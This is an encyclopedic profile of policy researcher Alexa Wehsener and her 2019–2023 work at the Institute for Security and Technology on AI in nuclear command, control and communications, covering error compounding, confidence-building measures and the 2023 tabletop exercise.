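# Alexa Wehsener: career and work on AI and nuclear risk at the Institute for Security and Technology

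## Who is Alexa Wehsener, and what is known of her career?

Alexa Wehsener is a policy researcher who has written on artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that command nuclear weapons, and on how the leaders of nuclear-armed states can reach each other in a crisis. She did this work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a San Francisco Bay Area non-profit that was called Technology for Global Security until the summer of 2020. She is a named co-author of four texts: a November 2019 magazine article, two IST reports from February and July 2023, and the August 2023 proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the little biographical detail available comes from a three-sentence author note beneath the 2019 article.

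### The concepts behind the work

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people and technology that connect a national leader to nuclear forces. It gathers early warning of an attack, lets leaders confer, and carries launch orders to the crews who would execute them. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) set out two demands on any such system: the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps meet one demand tends to make the other harder to meet. For instance, giving officers in the field the power to launch makes retaliation more certain if the capital is destroyed, but it also makes an unauthorized launch easier. Wehsener and her co-authors quote the nuclear analysts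 Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda on how states handle this tradeoff. A state that favors restraint builds a system that fails safe, meaning that a fault does not cause a launch, while a state that strongly favors being able to launch may end up with a system that fails deadly.

The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many other military networks and sensors feed into them. "Putting AI into NC3" can therefore mean anything from cleaning up a radio signal to advising a president during an attack. Research like Wehsener's starts from the American arrangements partly because much more is public about them than about any other country's.

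Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate once a crisis has begun. It depends a good deal on how far each side trusts its own command system. Commanders who suspect that a cyberattack could cut them off from their weapons have a motive to fire while they still can. Wehsener and colleagues call this propensity "use-them-or-lose-them". Engineering problems, such as whether an adversary can feed false data to a warning algorithm, therefore also affect strategic stability.

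A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step short of a binding arms treaty that makes misunderstanding between states less likely, such as a hotline between capitals or a declared limit on the use of a technology in a weapon. CBMs recur in Wehsener's 2023 work because she and her co-authors thought a full arms control regime for AI was unlikely in the near term, so they looked for measures that states might still accept.

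### The years before Technology for Global Security

The earliest firm date in her career is November 4, 2019, when the online defense magazine *War on the Rocks* published *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019). According to the author note, she was then a research analyst at Technology for Global Security who "currently focuses most of her work on U.S. NC3". She had previously worked at START and contributed to work with UC Berkeley's Nuclear Policy Working Group, though the note gives no dates or job titles for either.

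START is the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, a research and teaching center at the University of Maryland. START says it began in 2005 as a Center of Excellence of the US Department of Homeland Security, with a first grant of $12 million. Its social scientists study how people and groups turn to terrorism, how terrorism ends, and what governments and communities can do about it. They work only with unclassified material and maintain the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks around the world since 1970.

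It is unclear what Wehsener did at START. The center takes research interns every term for 10 to 20 hours a week, so "worked at" could mean a student placement or a staff job. It is also unclear whether her interest in nuclear issues began there. START has a research area on unconventional weapons and a database of attacks on nuclear facilities, but no source connects her to either, and most of the center's work has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

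The Nuclear Policy Working Group is much closer to Wehsener's later work. Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at UC Berkeley, founded and directs it. *PPNT Speakers* (2022), a set of biographies for a training program on nuclear threats run by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), describes the group as an interdisciplinary team of "scholars" who develop policy proposals on nuclear security. Older versions of Goldblum's biography, in IGCC's 2016 and 2018 speaker lists, describe the members as students, and the 2016 version specifies undergraduate and graduate students.

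Wehsener contributed before November 2019, so she may well have been a student at the time. This inference is fairly loose. According to the author note, she contributed to work *with* the group, which an outside researcher could also have done, and the note lists no degree from Berkeley or anywhere else.

### From Technology for Global Security to IST

Technology for Global Security (Tech4GS), which Reiner and Wehsener called "a Bay Area think tank and accelerator", was still a young organization in 2019. The Institute for Security and Technology's *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020) dates its beginnings to around 2016, when a small group of national security professionals and California entrepreneurs set out to build it. The founders believed that technology was moving faster than policymaking, and that the people who understood technology seldom talked to the people who made policy.

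In 2019 Tech4GS asked its contacts in industry, government and civil society what they needed from it. They wanted more trusted places to meet, experts from outside the usual circle, and someone to see ideas through to implementation. According to its leadership, those answers led to the organization's relaunch. On July 30, 2020, Tech4GS announced that it would become the Institute for Security and Technology, with a Policy Lab for analysis, a unit called the Tech Works for building prototypes, and a formal network of outside partners. The Policy Lab's remit included nuclear security and the effects of machine learning on national security policy, and Wehsener's work covers both.

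The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) held an online launch event on August 4. The speakers included Joseph Votel, a retired general who had led US Central Command, and Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-ads site craigslist. The choice of speakers suggests that the institute wanted to reach people in both the military and technology.

Tech4GS is the earlier name of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Philip Reiner, Wehsener's 2019 co-author, led the organization under both names, and IST dates its work on AI and national security to 2017, three years before it took its present name. Wehsener's affiliation with Tech4GS in 2019 and IST in 2023 therefore does not indicate a change of employer. Whether she worked there continuously is unknown, because no dated source places her anywhere between November 2019 and February 2023.

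The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* in February 2023, and it says on the report's web page that its team had been working on the subject "over the past year". If Wehsener was on the project from the start, she was at IST, or at least working with it, by early 2022.

### The 2023 publications and after

The foreword to *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) states her affiliation most plainly. It introduces her and Mishra as being from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), though it misspells her surname as "Wehsenser". IST posted the report on July 20, 2023. The August 2023 workshop proceedings also give her affiliation as IST.

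The order of names on these publications may indicate that Wehsener's role grew. Reiner comes before her on the 2019 article, but that order is alphabetical, so it is not evidence of their roles. On both 2023 reports her name comes first, ahead of co-authors who would precede her alphabetically, including Reiner, the head of the organization. In policy research that usually means the first author did most of the writing or ran the project, but this is only a convention, and the title pages do not list who did what.

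The available record of Wehsener's career ends in August 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's staff list did not include her in May 2026, which is good evidence that she had left by then but does not show when. The institute's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), the materials for an exercise on the subject of her February 2023 report, credits the design to Sylvia Mishra, Christian Steins, Philip Reiner and Doug Randall. This is weaker evidence that she had left, because she could have been on the staff in October 2025 but working on something else.

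The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) keeps pages for some people who used to work there. Its page for Zoë Brammer, for example, is labeled "IST Alum" and describes Brammer's work at the institute. No such page is known for Wehsener. Her degrees, job title at IST, dates of arrival and departure, and any later post remain undocumented.

In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced two new centers, one of them for technology and strategic stability, which is close to Wehsener's former subject.

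### The people she wrote with

Philip Reiner spent almost a decade as a civil servant in the Pentagon's policy office. For the last four years he was on loan to the National Security Council staff, where he finished as President Obama's senior director for South Asia. In earlier White House jobs he worked on Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to *Philip Reiner*, a biography from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation. Pakistan and its rival India both have nuclear weapons, so this experience was relevant to his later study of nuclear crises.

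According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Philip Reiner*, Reiner is the organization's co-founder and chief executive, a post he still held in December 2026. He also hosts *The Fourth Leg*, the institute's podcast on the modernization of nuclear command systems. Reiner was thus interested in NC3 himself, and Wehsener's work on it was part of a larger program.

Andrew Reddie and Leah Walker, two of her co-authors on the February 2023 report, were at UC Berkeley. In 2022 Reddie was an assistant professor of practice in cybersecurity there and the founder and director of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. He worked on nuclear weapons policy, wargaming and new military technologies. According to IGCC, he had previously held roles at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two of the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The February report also acknowledges Sandia's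 help with the research.

Reddie and Wehsener may have had an earlier link through Goldblum, who founded the group Wehsener had contributed to before 2019. *School of Strategic Force Studies*, a web page of STRATCOM, the military command responsible for US nuclear forces, lists academic contacts by university and places Reddie beside Goldblum under Berkeley. No source establishes whether Reddie and Wehsener met through this connection.

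Sylvia Mishra, who co-wrote the July 2023 report, was Wehsener's colleague at IST. In 2020 she had written about nuclear weapons in film for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The July report appeared the week the film *Oppenheimer* was released, and its foreword cites that piece. Mishra continued to work on crisis communication, and IST's *IST Launches New Crisis Communications Resilience Working Group* lists her and Reiner as the group's co-chairs.

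### From nuclear policy to AI

Of the two organizations with which Wehsener is known to have been affiliated early on, one studied terrorism and the other nuclear security. Neither was an AI organization. The first dated source, from November 2019, is an article she wrote with Reiner about deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Its author note says she works on US nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). In the article, Reiner and Wehsener refer to research already under way, including interviews with specialists in both AI and nuclear weapons, so she had turned to AI before it was published.

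She most likely came to AI through nuclear command, at an organization that had been studying AI and security since 2017 and whose head cared particularly about NC3. The 2019 note supports this, since it lists her specialty as NC3 and does not mention AI. But this is an inference, and a computer science degree or an earlier technical job would weaken it. The available record does not include her education.

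Her publications suggest that Wehsener was a nuclear policy researcher who worked on AI where it affected nuclear risk. Calling her an "AI researcher" would overstate what she is known to have done, and her later publications do not show a steady move from one field to the other. The February 2023 report is about AI inside nuclear systems. In the July report, AI is only one of several threats to communication between leaders, along with cyberattacks, deepfakes and quantum computing. Of the four texts, only the August proceedings are about AI in general. They borrow only the idea of the CBM from nuclear policy, and Wehsener was one of many contributors.

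## What did Wehsener and Reiner argue about AI in nuclear command in 2019?

In August 2019 two deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested in *War on the Rocks* that the United States might need an AI system able to order a nuclear response. Wehsener and Reiner replied in the same magazine on November 4. They did not want such a system, but they complained that public debate had produced little more than *Terminator* GIFs and exasperated tweets. They thought it was neglecting a more practical question about which parts of NC3, other than the launch decision, would come to use AI.

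### The proposal they answered

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, began with the time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin argued that newer Russian and Chinese weapons were cutting it again, because stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. If the command system is too slow to respond, an adversary may conclude that a surprise attack could work, which weakens deterrence.

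They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the appropriate approved response and direct the forces to carry it out. They also gave three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and still retaliate, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack, or place missiles near its adversaries' borders so that they felt the same time pressure and agreed to negotiate.

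Wehsener and Reiner were more cautious than their title suggests. They called AI "no panacea" and admitted that nuclear war offers no chance for the repeated practice that a program uses to learn Go. They wrote that they were less concerned with which option the country took than with getting it to stop ignoring the shrinking decision time.

Other critics denied that the time was shrinking much. O'Brien (2019) pointed out in *Whither Skynet?* that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives leaders more warning, and that submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Field (2019) interviewed the political scientist Michael Horowitz for *Strangelove redux* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Horowitz thought that a country sure of its ability to retaliate can tolerate some loss of warning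 time. Reiner and Wehsener did not take up this dispute. They wrote that concerns about gaps in American NC3 should be taken seriously, then discussed what AI could do about them.

### What counts as a dead hand

Reiner and Wehsener defined a dead hand as an automated system that processes signs of an attack and has the authority to launch without human involvement. The name comes from the Soviet Union's Perimetr (also spelled Perimeter), which used signal rockets to radio launch orders to the missile force if other communications were lost. They described it as "not as ominous as it sounds" because humans were to stay fully involved. The United States had a comparable device, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but never built it into a dead hand, for fear of accidents.

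Reiner and Wehsener were surer about Perimetr than the evidence allows. Four months earlier, their own organization had published *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) by Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control researcher. Ryabikhin reported that the commander of Russia's missile forces had confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty, but he wrote that its capabilities are unknown. He also passed on an unconfirmed report that its central component runs on AI software. Field describes three officers in a bunker who were to launch the command rockets once the system had detected a nuclear explosion and the loss of the Soviet leadership, which fits Reiner and Wehsener's account. Lowther and McGiffin cite a description of a system that became "ultrafast and automated" after the leadership had activated it, which fits less well.

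On any of these accounts, the 2019 American proposal went further than Perimetr. Lowther and McGiffin said their system would differ because it would determine the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. It might therefore launch before anything had exploded.

### "In some ways, we are already there"

Reiner and Wehsener mainly argued that AI would enter American NC3 because, to varying degrees, it already had. Both superpowers had used the most advanced AI of the day to automate early warning during the Cold War. The open questions were where newer techniques would be used, how extensively and at what risk. Reiner and Wehsener cited two signs that officials were debating this internally. General John Hyten, the former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), had said AI could play an important part in NC3, and the director of STRATCOM's new NC3 Enterprise Center wanted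 to recruit machine-learning engineers. They also saw a commercial reason to expect adoption, since defense contractors make their living by integrating whatever technology can be integrated.

The claim that AI has long been part of nuclear weapons systems depends on a wide definition of AI. In *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists paper, Hays (2026) notes that the SAGE air defense network used large computers to process radar data, and that by the 1970s warning satellites used software to tell missile plumes from background clutter. But Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser, considers today's machine learning to be of "an entirely different order of speed and scope". A long record with rule-based automation is therefore weak evidence about whether deep learning would be safe in the same role. Reiner and Wehsener partly accepted this, since all their detailed questions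 were about deep learning. Reiner has kept the broad claim. The Institute for Security and Technology introduces *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a primer by him and Mishra, by stating that AI has been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades.

### The count of 93-plus systems

The most original part of the article is an estimate of how much of NC3 could use deep learning. Using unclassified sources, Reiner and Wehsener identified about 99 American NC3 systems. After interviewing specialists in AI and NC3, they judged about 39 percent of these systems to be plausible candidates. Most of their examples, including equipment in submarine radio rooms, handle communications: frequency modulation, signal processing, and the transmission of voice and data.

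They then extrapolated from the systems they had found to the whole enterprise, which existing estimates put at 107 to 240 systems, and arrived at "93-plus". The article does not explain the calculation, but 39 percent of 240 is 93.6. A follow-up on the same research, C4ISRNET's *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020), confirms that the figure uses the high-end estimate. The same method gives about 42 with the low estimate.

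The extrapolation also assumes that the systems missing from the sample resemble those in it. That may be wrong, because the most sensitive systems are probably the hardest to find in open sources, and they may be more or less suited to deep learning than a radio terminal. If the total is 240, 141 systems were missing from the sample. The true number of candidates could be anywhere from 39, if none of the missing systems qualified, to 180, if all of them did.

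Estimates of the total have continued to vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimated 204 systems, and the January 2026 edition gives 250. Much depends on what counts as one system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, a report on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, puts the Air Force's share at 70 percent of the Defense Department's NC3 systems and counts 62 components in that share, which would imply a total of only about 89. One reason for the "plus" in Reiner and Wehsener's own count is that it mostly left out space systems, which they considered prime candidates.

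"Plausible" here means only that deep learning might help. None of the designers they had spoken to said they intended to use it in these systems. The 39 percent is the better figure to take from the article, as a rough expert judgment about the visible part of NC3. The 93 is an upper-end projection from that figure, not a forecast.

### How errors could add up

Reiner and Wehsener asked what happens to the overall error rate as more subsystems use deep learning and pass their results upward. They gave no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that each subsystem errs 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* subsystems errs is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 32 percent for 39 subsystems and about 61 percent for 93.

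Real subsystems may not err independently. Models trained on similar data can share a blind spot, and a single false input can mislead many of them at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) describes how someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer in November 1979. The tape supplied all the sensor data a real attack would produce, and Lin thinks an AI combining those sensors would almost certainly have mistaken it for a real attack. Somebody had to look outside the data to see that the alarm was false.

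If all 93 subsystems always failed together, something would go wrong only 1 percent of the time, but no subsystem would then be left to contradict the rest. Shared errors also matter to the article's question about "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service explains as basing a warning on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. Two sources that each err 1 percent of the time are both wrong once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if their errors always coincide. Running both streams through similar models could therefore undo some of the protection, even if the radar and satellites work perfectly.

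An error also has to spread before it can do harm. A crew can ask for a garbled message again, and a mistaken maintenance alert wastes only a spare part. The 61 percent is the chance of a fault somewhere, which is very different from the chance of a false warning reaching the president. How reassuring this is depends on whether people catch the errors. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would never trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroboration. In the simulator they did trust it, and afterwards they reported corroborating signs that had not existed.

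### Benefits, dangers and the call for outside experts

Reiner and Wehsener hoped for benefits such as catching false alarms and missed attacks, processing data faster, finding connections people would overlook, flagging unusual activity and improving decision aids. They weighed these against the risks of new ways for an adversary to attack and behavior that might emerge only once many systems interact. They also doubted that ordinary testing could certify a deep-learning system when nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions.

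The C4ISRNET follow-up is more pessimistic. It lists attacks specific to machine learning, such as planting a hidden trigger in a model or slightly altering its input to cause errors. It also predicts that NC3 with new machine-learning tools will be less credible, at least in the short term. If a state cannot show its rivals that its command system works, they may act sooner in a crisis.

Reiner and Wehsener concluded that the government could not design the next generation of NC3 alone and should involve deep-learning experts from Silicon Valley and elsewhere. The recommendation suited their own organization, which convened meetings between government and outside experts, but it has held up well. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2025, also wanted experts from technology companies and universities to support detailed studies of AI's influence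 on nuclear decisions. Reiner's Institute for Security and Technology has acted on the idea. *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) announces the academics, technologists and operators in its four working groups on AI and NC3.

### What later writers kept and changed

Shanahan, Lin and Hays agree with the 2019 article that humans must keep the launch decision and that AI could be useful elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control in 2024. Lin also says that no one has seriously proposed entrusting the launch decision to a computer. Lowther and McGiffin's article is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless a president's advance approval counts as the decision.

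Shanahan seems to directly contradict Reiner and Wehsener on whether AI is "already there". He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. They differ largely because they define AI differently, since he has newer AI in mind and Reiner and Wehsener were counting Cold War automation. But his statement is also a little too strong. Hays quotes testimony from March 2025 in which General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, spoke of opportunities to move toward adopting machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture". Hays makes the narrower and safer claim that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

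Shanahan's more important correction is that Reiner and Wehsener counted only systems inside NC3. He worries at least as much about AI in the intelligence, surveillance and conventional military systems around it, whose output may shape a nuclear decision without the decision-maker knowing that AI was involved. An error in one of those systems could cascade as Reiner and Wehsener feared, but a count of NC3 systems would not include the system where it began.

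Lin and Hays sort uses by risk instead of counting them. Lin considers a use safer when mistakes do little harm, industry already does something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear correct answer to check it against, the rest of the system can run without it, and an independent mechanism can limit the damage. By these criteria, predictive maintenance is much safer than recommending a course of action in a crisis. Hays also rates maintenance as low risk and automated launch-on-warning decisions as high risk. He rates the automatic rerouting of communications as medium risk because it could accidentally cut out key decision-makers. Some of the communications systems that dominate the 2019 list are therefore riskier than they look.

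All of this makes it less reassuring that a human will stay in the loop. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation for the leader, who technically decides but has no other information to go on. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organization, raised the same concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient.

The sharpest disagreement is over early warning, where Reiner and Wehsener had hoped AI would catch false alarms. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a January 2025 debate in which Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that faster analysis of a missile's flight path would give the president more time to think. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, replied that there is no training data for nuclear war and that AI handles novel situations badly. His point about novelty may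 be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since then. The lack of data is still a problem and is the stronger objection, because a warning model can be tested against simulated attacks and real false alarms but not against a real nuclear attack.

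## What did the 2023 studies of AI and nuclear stability find and propose?

The 2019 article was mostly about American equipment, with little on how rival states would react to AI in each other's command systems. Wehsener, Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Philip Reiner addressed that question in a report published on February 27, 2023. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance paid for the research. Six months later, Wehsener and 22 co-authors published the proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI in general.

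### How the February study worked

Wehsener and colleagues reviewed the literature, held roundtables, ran two workshops on opposite coasts of the United States, and staged a tabletop exercise. Participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, many of them specialists in AI safety. The study covered only AI that was available or likely to be deployed soon.

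It sorted the possible uses of AI in NC3 into four categories. Detection means finding signs of an attack in data from radar, sonar and infrared sensors. Decision support turns such information into options for a leader. Target identification means choosing what to strike, taking into account factors such as weather and likely civilian deaths. Implementation means sending the order to the forces, which AI might speed up. Wehsener and her co-authors thought the major danger in detection was that analysts and leaders often see only a system's output, and cannot tell what data went into it or whether someone has tampered with that data. They thought this problem was worse in decision support.

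They also compared four other nuclear states. They expected China to put AI into early warning because its military has long feared missing a stealthy attack. Russia might use neural networks to make its communications harder to jam. They found little information on France and the United Kingdom because both keep the details classified. The comparison is therefore mainly informed conjecture from open sources, but it supports their warning against assuming that other countries' systems resemble the American one.

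The exercise, called BOUNDAR(ies), cast players as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. They first considered whether to bring AI into NC3 and how to respond when an adversary tried to match or outdo them. In later rounds, the designers merged the AI outputs into a single data stream, fed it to an algorithm that advised on decisions, simulated attacks on the algorithm, and finally added targeting to it.

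The number of players is unknown. Wehsener and colleagues refer readers to the appendix for the full design, but the appendix contains only their scales of CBMs. The discussions took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not identify who said it. Readers usually cannot tell how many players held a particular view.

The exercise also had no comparison group. Wehsener and her co-authors thought the results would probably have been "very different" without the AI researchers, who knew the right questions to ask. That is plausible, but they would have had to run the same scenarios with policymakers alone to test it. They also regretted the absence of Chinese and Russian views. The exercise produced a useful list of problems that well-informed people raised, but it is weak evidence of how leaders in any country would behave.

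### What the players trusted

Players had more confidence in advice from people than from machines. Some said that officials have learned how much to doubt human intelligence reports, but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others answered that people may overrate human intelligence too. Wehsener and colleagues did not report the size of the gap but suggested it as a subject for further study.

This distrust probably would not survive a real crisis. The players themselves worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which the pilots in Field's simulator study had shown. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the August proceedings (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), recounts a military example. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians, after its Aegis weapon system had mistaken the airliner for a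 military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he kept his view to himself because he thought Aegis was better at identification than he was. Aegis eventually corrected its mistake, but the operators stuck with the first reading.

The exercise also took place before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By September 2025, US federal agencies were piloting generative AI tools, according to Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association. Officials are probably more used to advice from AI now than the players were, and Wehsener and her co-authors suggested that familiarity might reduce the distrust.

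Engineers used "explainability" to mean technical methods for making a model's workings visible, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. An official who hears that a warning system is explainable might therefore expect an answer that nobody can give in the few minutes available. Policymakers distrusted the fictional systems in the exercise because they were hard to understand. Engineers questioned whether the systems were realistic, so some of that distrust may have concerned machines that nobody would build.

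Another major fear among players was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from or receives, which can make it give wrong answers. Players often asked how they could be sure this had not happened, and they worried most when a decision depended on one system that fused many sources. Even a failed attack may do harm, because leaders who suspect poisoning may disbelieve a correct warning. Some players proposed going back to the last dataset they trusted, but it was unclear whether this was technically feasible.

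Players readily accepted CasX, a fictional tool for reducing casualties, but were divided over DialY, which analyzed the risk of escalation. Some thought DialY would suit a non-nuclear conflict better, or would be useful if it offered ways to reduce the risk. The split fits Lin's criterion that AI is safer where its output can be checked against a clear correct answer. Casualty estimates can draw on population data and the known effects of weapons, but escalation depends on what an adversary's leaders are thinking. CasX may still deserve more suspicion than players gave it, because a tool for reducing casualties could make a nuclear strike easier to order.

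Even wary players were willing to leave the systems on during a crisis. Some wanted to use the crisis to measure the systems' accuracy without relying on them. Technical participants found it more defensible to treat an algorithm's output as an idea for people to check than to use it to confirm what people already suspected. Both arrangements require discipline under extreme pressure. A leader who has seen a machine's recommendation cannot easily disregard it, even if it is labeled a test.

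Several players wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, so their distrust of AI did not always make them more restrained. They also feared that an adversary in a hurry would skip testing. Helping a rival test its systems could lower the risk of an accidental war but could also give the rival better weapons.

### Why they proposed confidence-building measures

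Wehsener and colleagues saw considerable obstacles to a full arms control regime. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US-Russian ban on a class of missiles, had collapsed, and major powers were reluctant to limit a technology whose military value was still uncertain. China and Russia had largely avoided talks on how emerging technologies affect deterrence. It was also unclear what a treaty should regulate. Computing power is probably the easiest part of AI to verify, because inspectors can track chips, but they cannot tell from a chip count whether a government has put AI into its warning system. A ban on particular uses would address the danger directly but be much harder to verify.

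They disliked the popular proposal for an "IAEA for compute", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some countries accept the agency's inspections only under voluntary arrangements, and others are outside the nuclear nonproliferation regime.

Confidence-building measures let states start with easier steps. Wehsener and colleagues sorted the proposals from the exercise and discussions into four kinds. Each kind ranges from actions one government can take alone to actions that require many governments.

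| Kind of measure | An easier version | A harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in weapons and NC3 | An official states that the country will not build an AI dead hand | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement on AI in NC3 |
| Standards for safety and responsible use | An official promises national testing standards for nuclear systems | States agree on testing standards and accept inspections |
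| Communication and crisis response | An agency sets up a team for incidents involving AI | Teams from several countries work together during a crisis |
| Education and shared knowledge | A department arranges regular briefings by AI experts | Officials and AI researchers from several countries meet regularly |

The easier versions are appealing because they involve little effort, but this also makes them weak, since a rival has little reason to believe a public promise about secret software. Testing standards with inspections would be more convincing, but they would require the kind of access that states refuse in arms control talks. The technical participants thought states could be open about standards without revealing sensitive methods. But they did not expect testing to be enough, because no set of verification tools could certify a system as safe. They therefore also wanted more AI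 red teams, groups that attack a system to find its flaws.

### The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted the workshop on foundation models that led to the August proceedings. Developers train these models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on vast amounts of data and can adapt them to many tasks. Companies build most foundation models, so many of the proposed measures need companies as well as governments to act.

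Shoker and colleagues list seven measures with different aims. Crisis hotlines would help states establish who or what was responsible for a threatening act. Incident sharing would spread the lessons of accidents and near misses. System cards, which describe a model's intended uses and known limits, would let outsiders learn what it can do without revealing how to copy it. Watermarks and provenance records would help people recognize AI-generated content, such as the 2022 deepfake in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Joint red teaming and tabletop exercises would let rivals discover dangers together. AI labs could also share datasets and evaluations that help models refuse dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons. This is a confidence-building measure only in a loose sense, because it mainly aims to stop misuse by terrorists and other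 non-state groups and does less to prevent misunderstanding between states.

The proceedings acknowledge weaknesses in the proposals. System cards often describe a base model that outsiders cannot use, so a state could exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Compressing an image can remove some watermarks. Workshop participants did not settle what would count as an "incident" or why a company should report one.

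Shoker and colleagues were more hopeful than the February players about sharing safety work. They regarded safety and performance as separate lines of research, so labs could cooperate on safety without giving away their work on performance. This separation works fairly well for a chatbot's refusals but less well for nuclear command, where a warning system with fewer false alarms is both safer and militarily better.

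The proceedings cite the February report for the idea that allies and adversaries might develop basic safety tests together. Reddie, Walker and Wehsener worked on both texts.

Wehsener's part in the August text is hard to judge, so no particular proposal in it can safely be attributed to her. The authorship note lists Sarah Shoker of OpenAI and Reddie first, in order of contribution, and everyone else alphabetically, which makes Wehsener 22nd. All the authors contributed substantively, but this could mean sharing ideas at the workshop, writing, or commenting on drafts. According to the note, the claims do not represent the views of any author's organization, so the text is not an IST or OpenAI position.

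### From the Biden-Xi statement to 2026

IST continued to work with the bureau that had paid for the February study. In October 2023 it hosted the bureau's head, Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart, at a meeting in San Francisco on the responsible use of AI.

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

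The statement resembles the limits on AI that Wehsener and colleagues had proposed, but no source shows that their report influenced it. As Shanahan notes, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment before the report appeared, in a 2022 UN paper, though without mentioning AI. China's agreement in Lima was new. Shanahan also notes that the State Department had dropped a similar pledge from the final version of its Political Declaration on military AI, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

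The Lima statement is nonbinding and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would rule out a "dead hand" system that launches a retaliatory strike automatically, but it would not stop either country from using AI to detect an attack, recommend a response or pick targets, which were the uses that most worried the players in 2023.

IST returned to those uses on April 10, 2025, at a workshop in Washington for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. Longview Philanthropy, a private funder, supported it. The exercise materials, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, set out four possible worlds that differ in how far states have put AI into NC3 and what rules they have agreed on:

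- In the "AI Stability Zone", AI is widespread in NC3, but near-disasters caused by AI errors have persuaded most nuclear-armed states to accept common rules. AI may not change or recommend nuclear target lists.
- In the "AI Arms Race" there are no rules, and AI systems update target lists in real time.
- "Human-Controlled Stability" keeps AI to support work such as logistics and maintenance, though some states are quietly hedging.
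- In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not.

The 2023 players had to get through a crisis, while the 2025 participants worked backward from each world, naming the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 to produce it. The materials contain the questions but not the participants' answers, so they show what IST considered important, not what the experts concluded. The inclusion of a world with widespread AI and strong rules is notable because it implies that the amount of AI in NC3 is less decisive than the rules around it.

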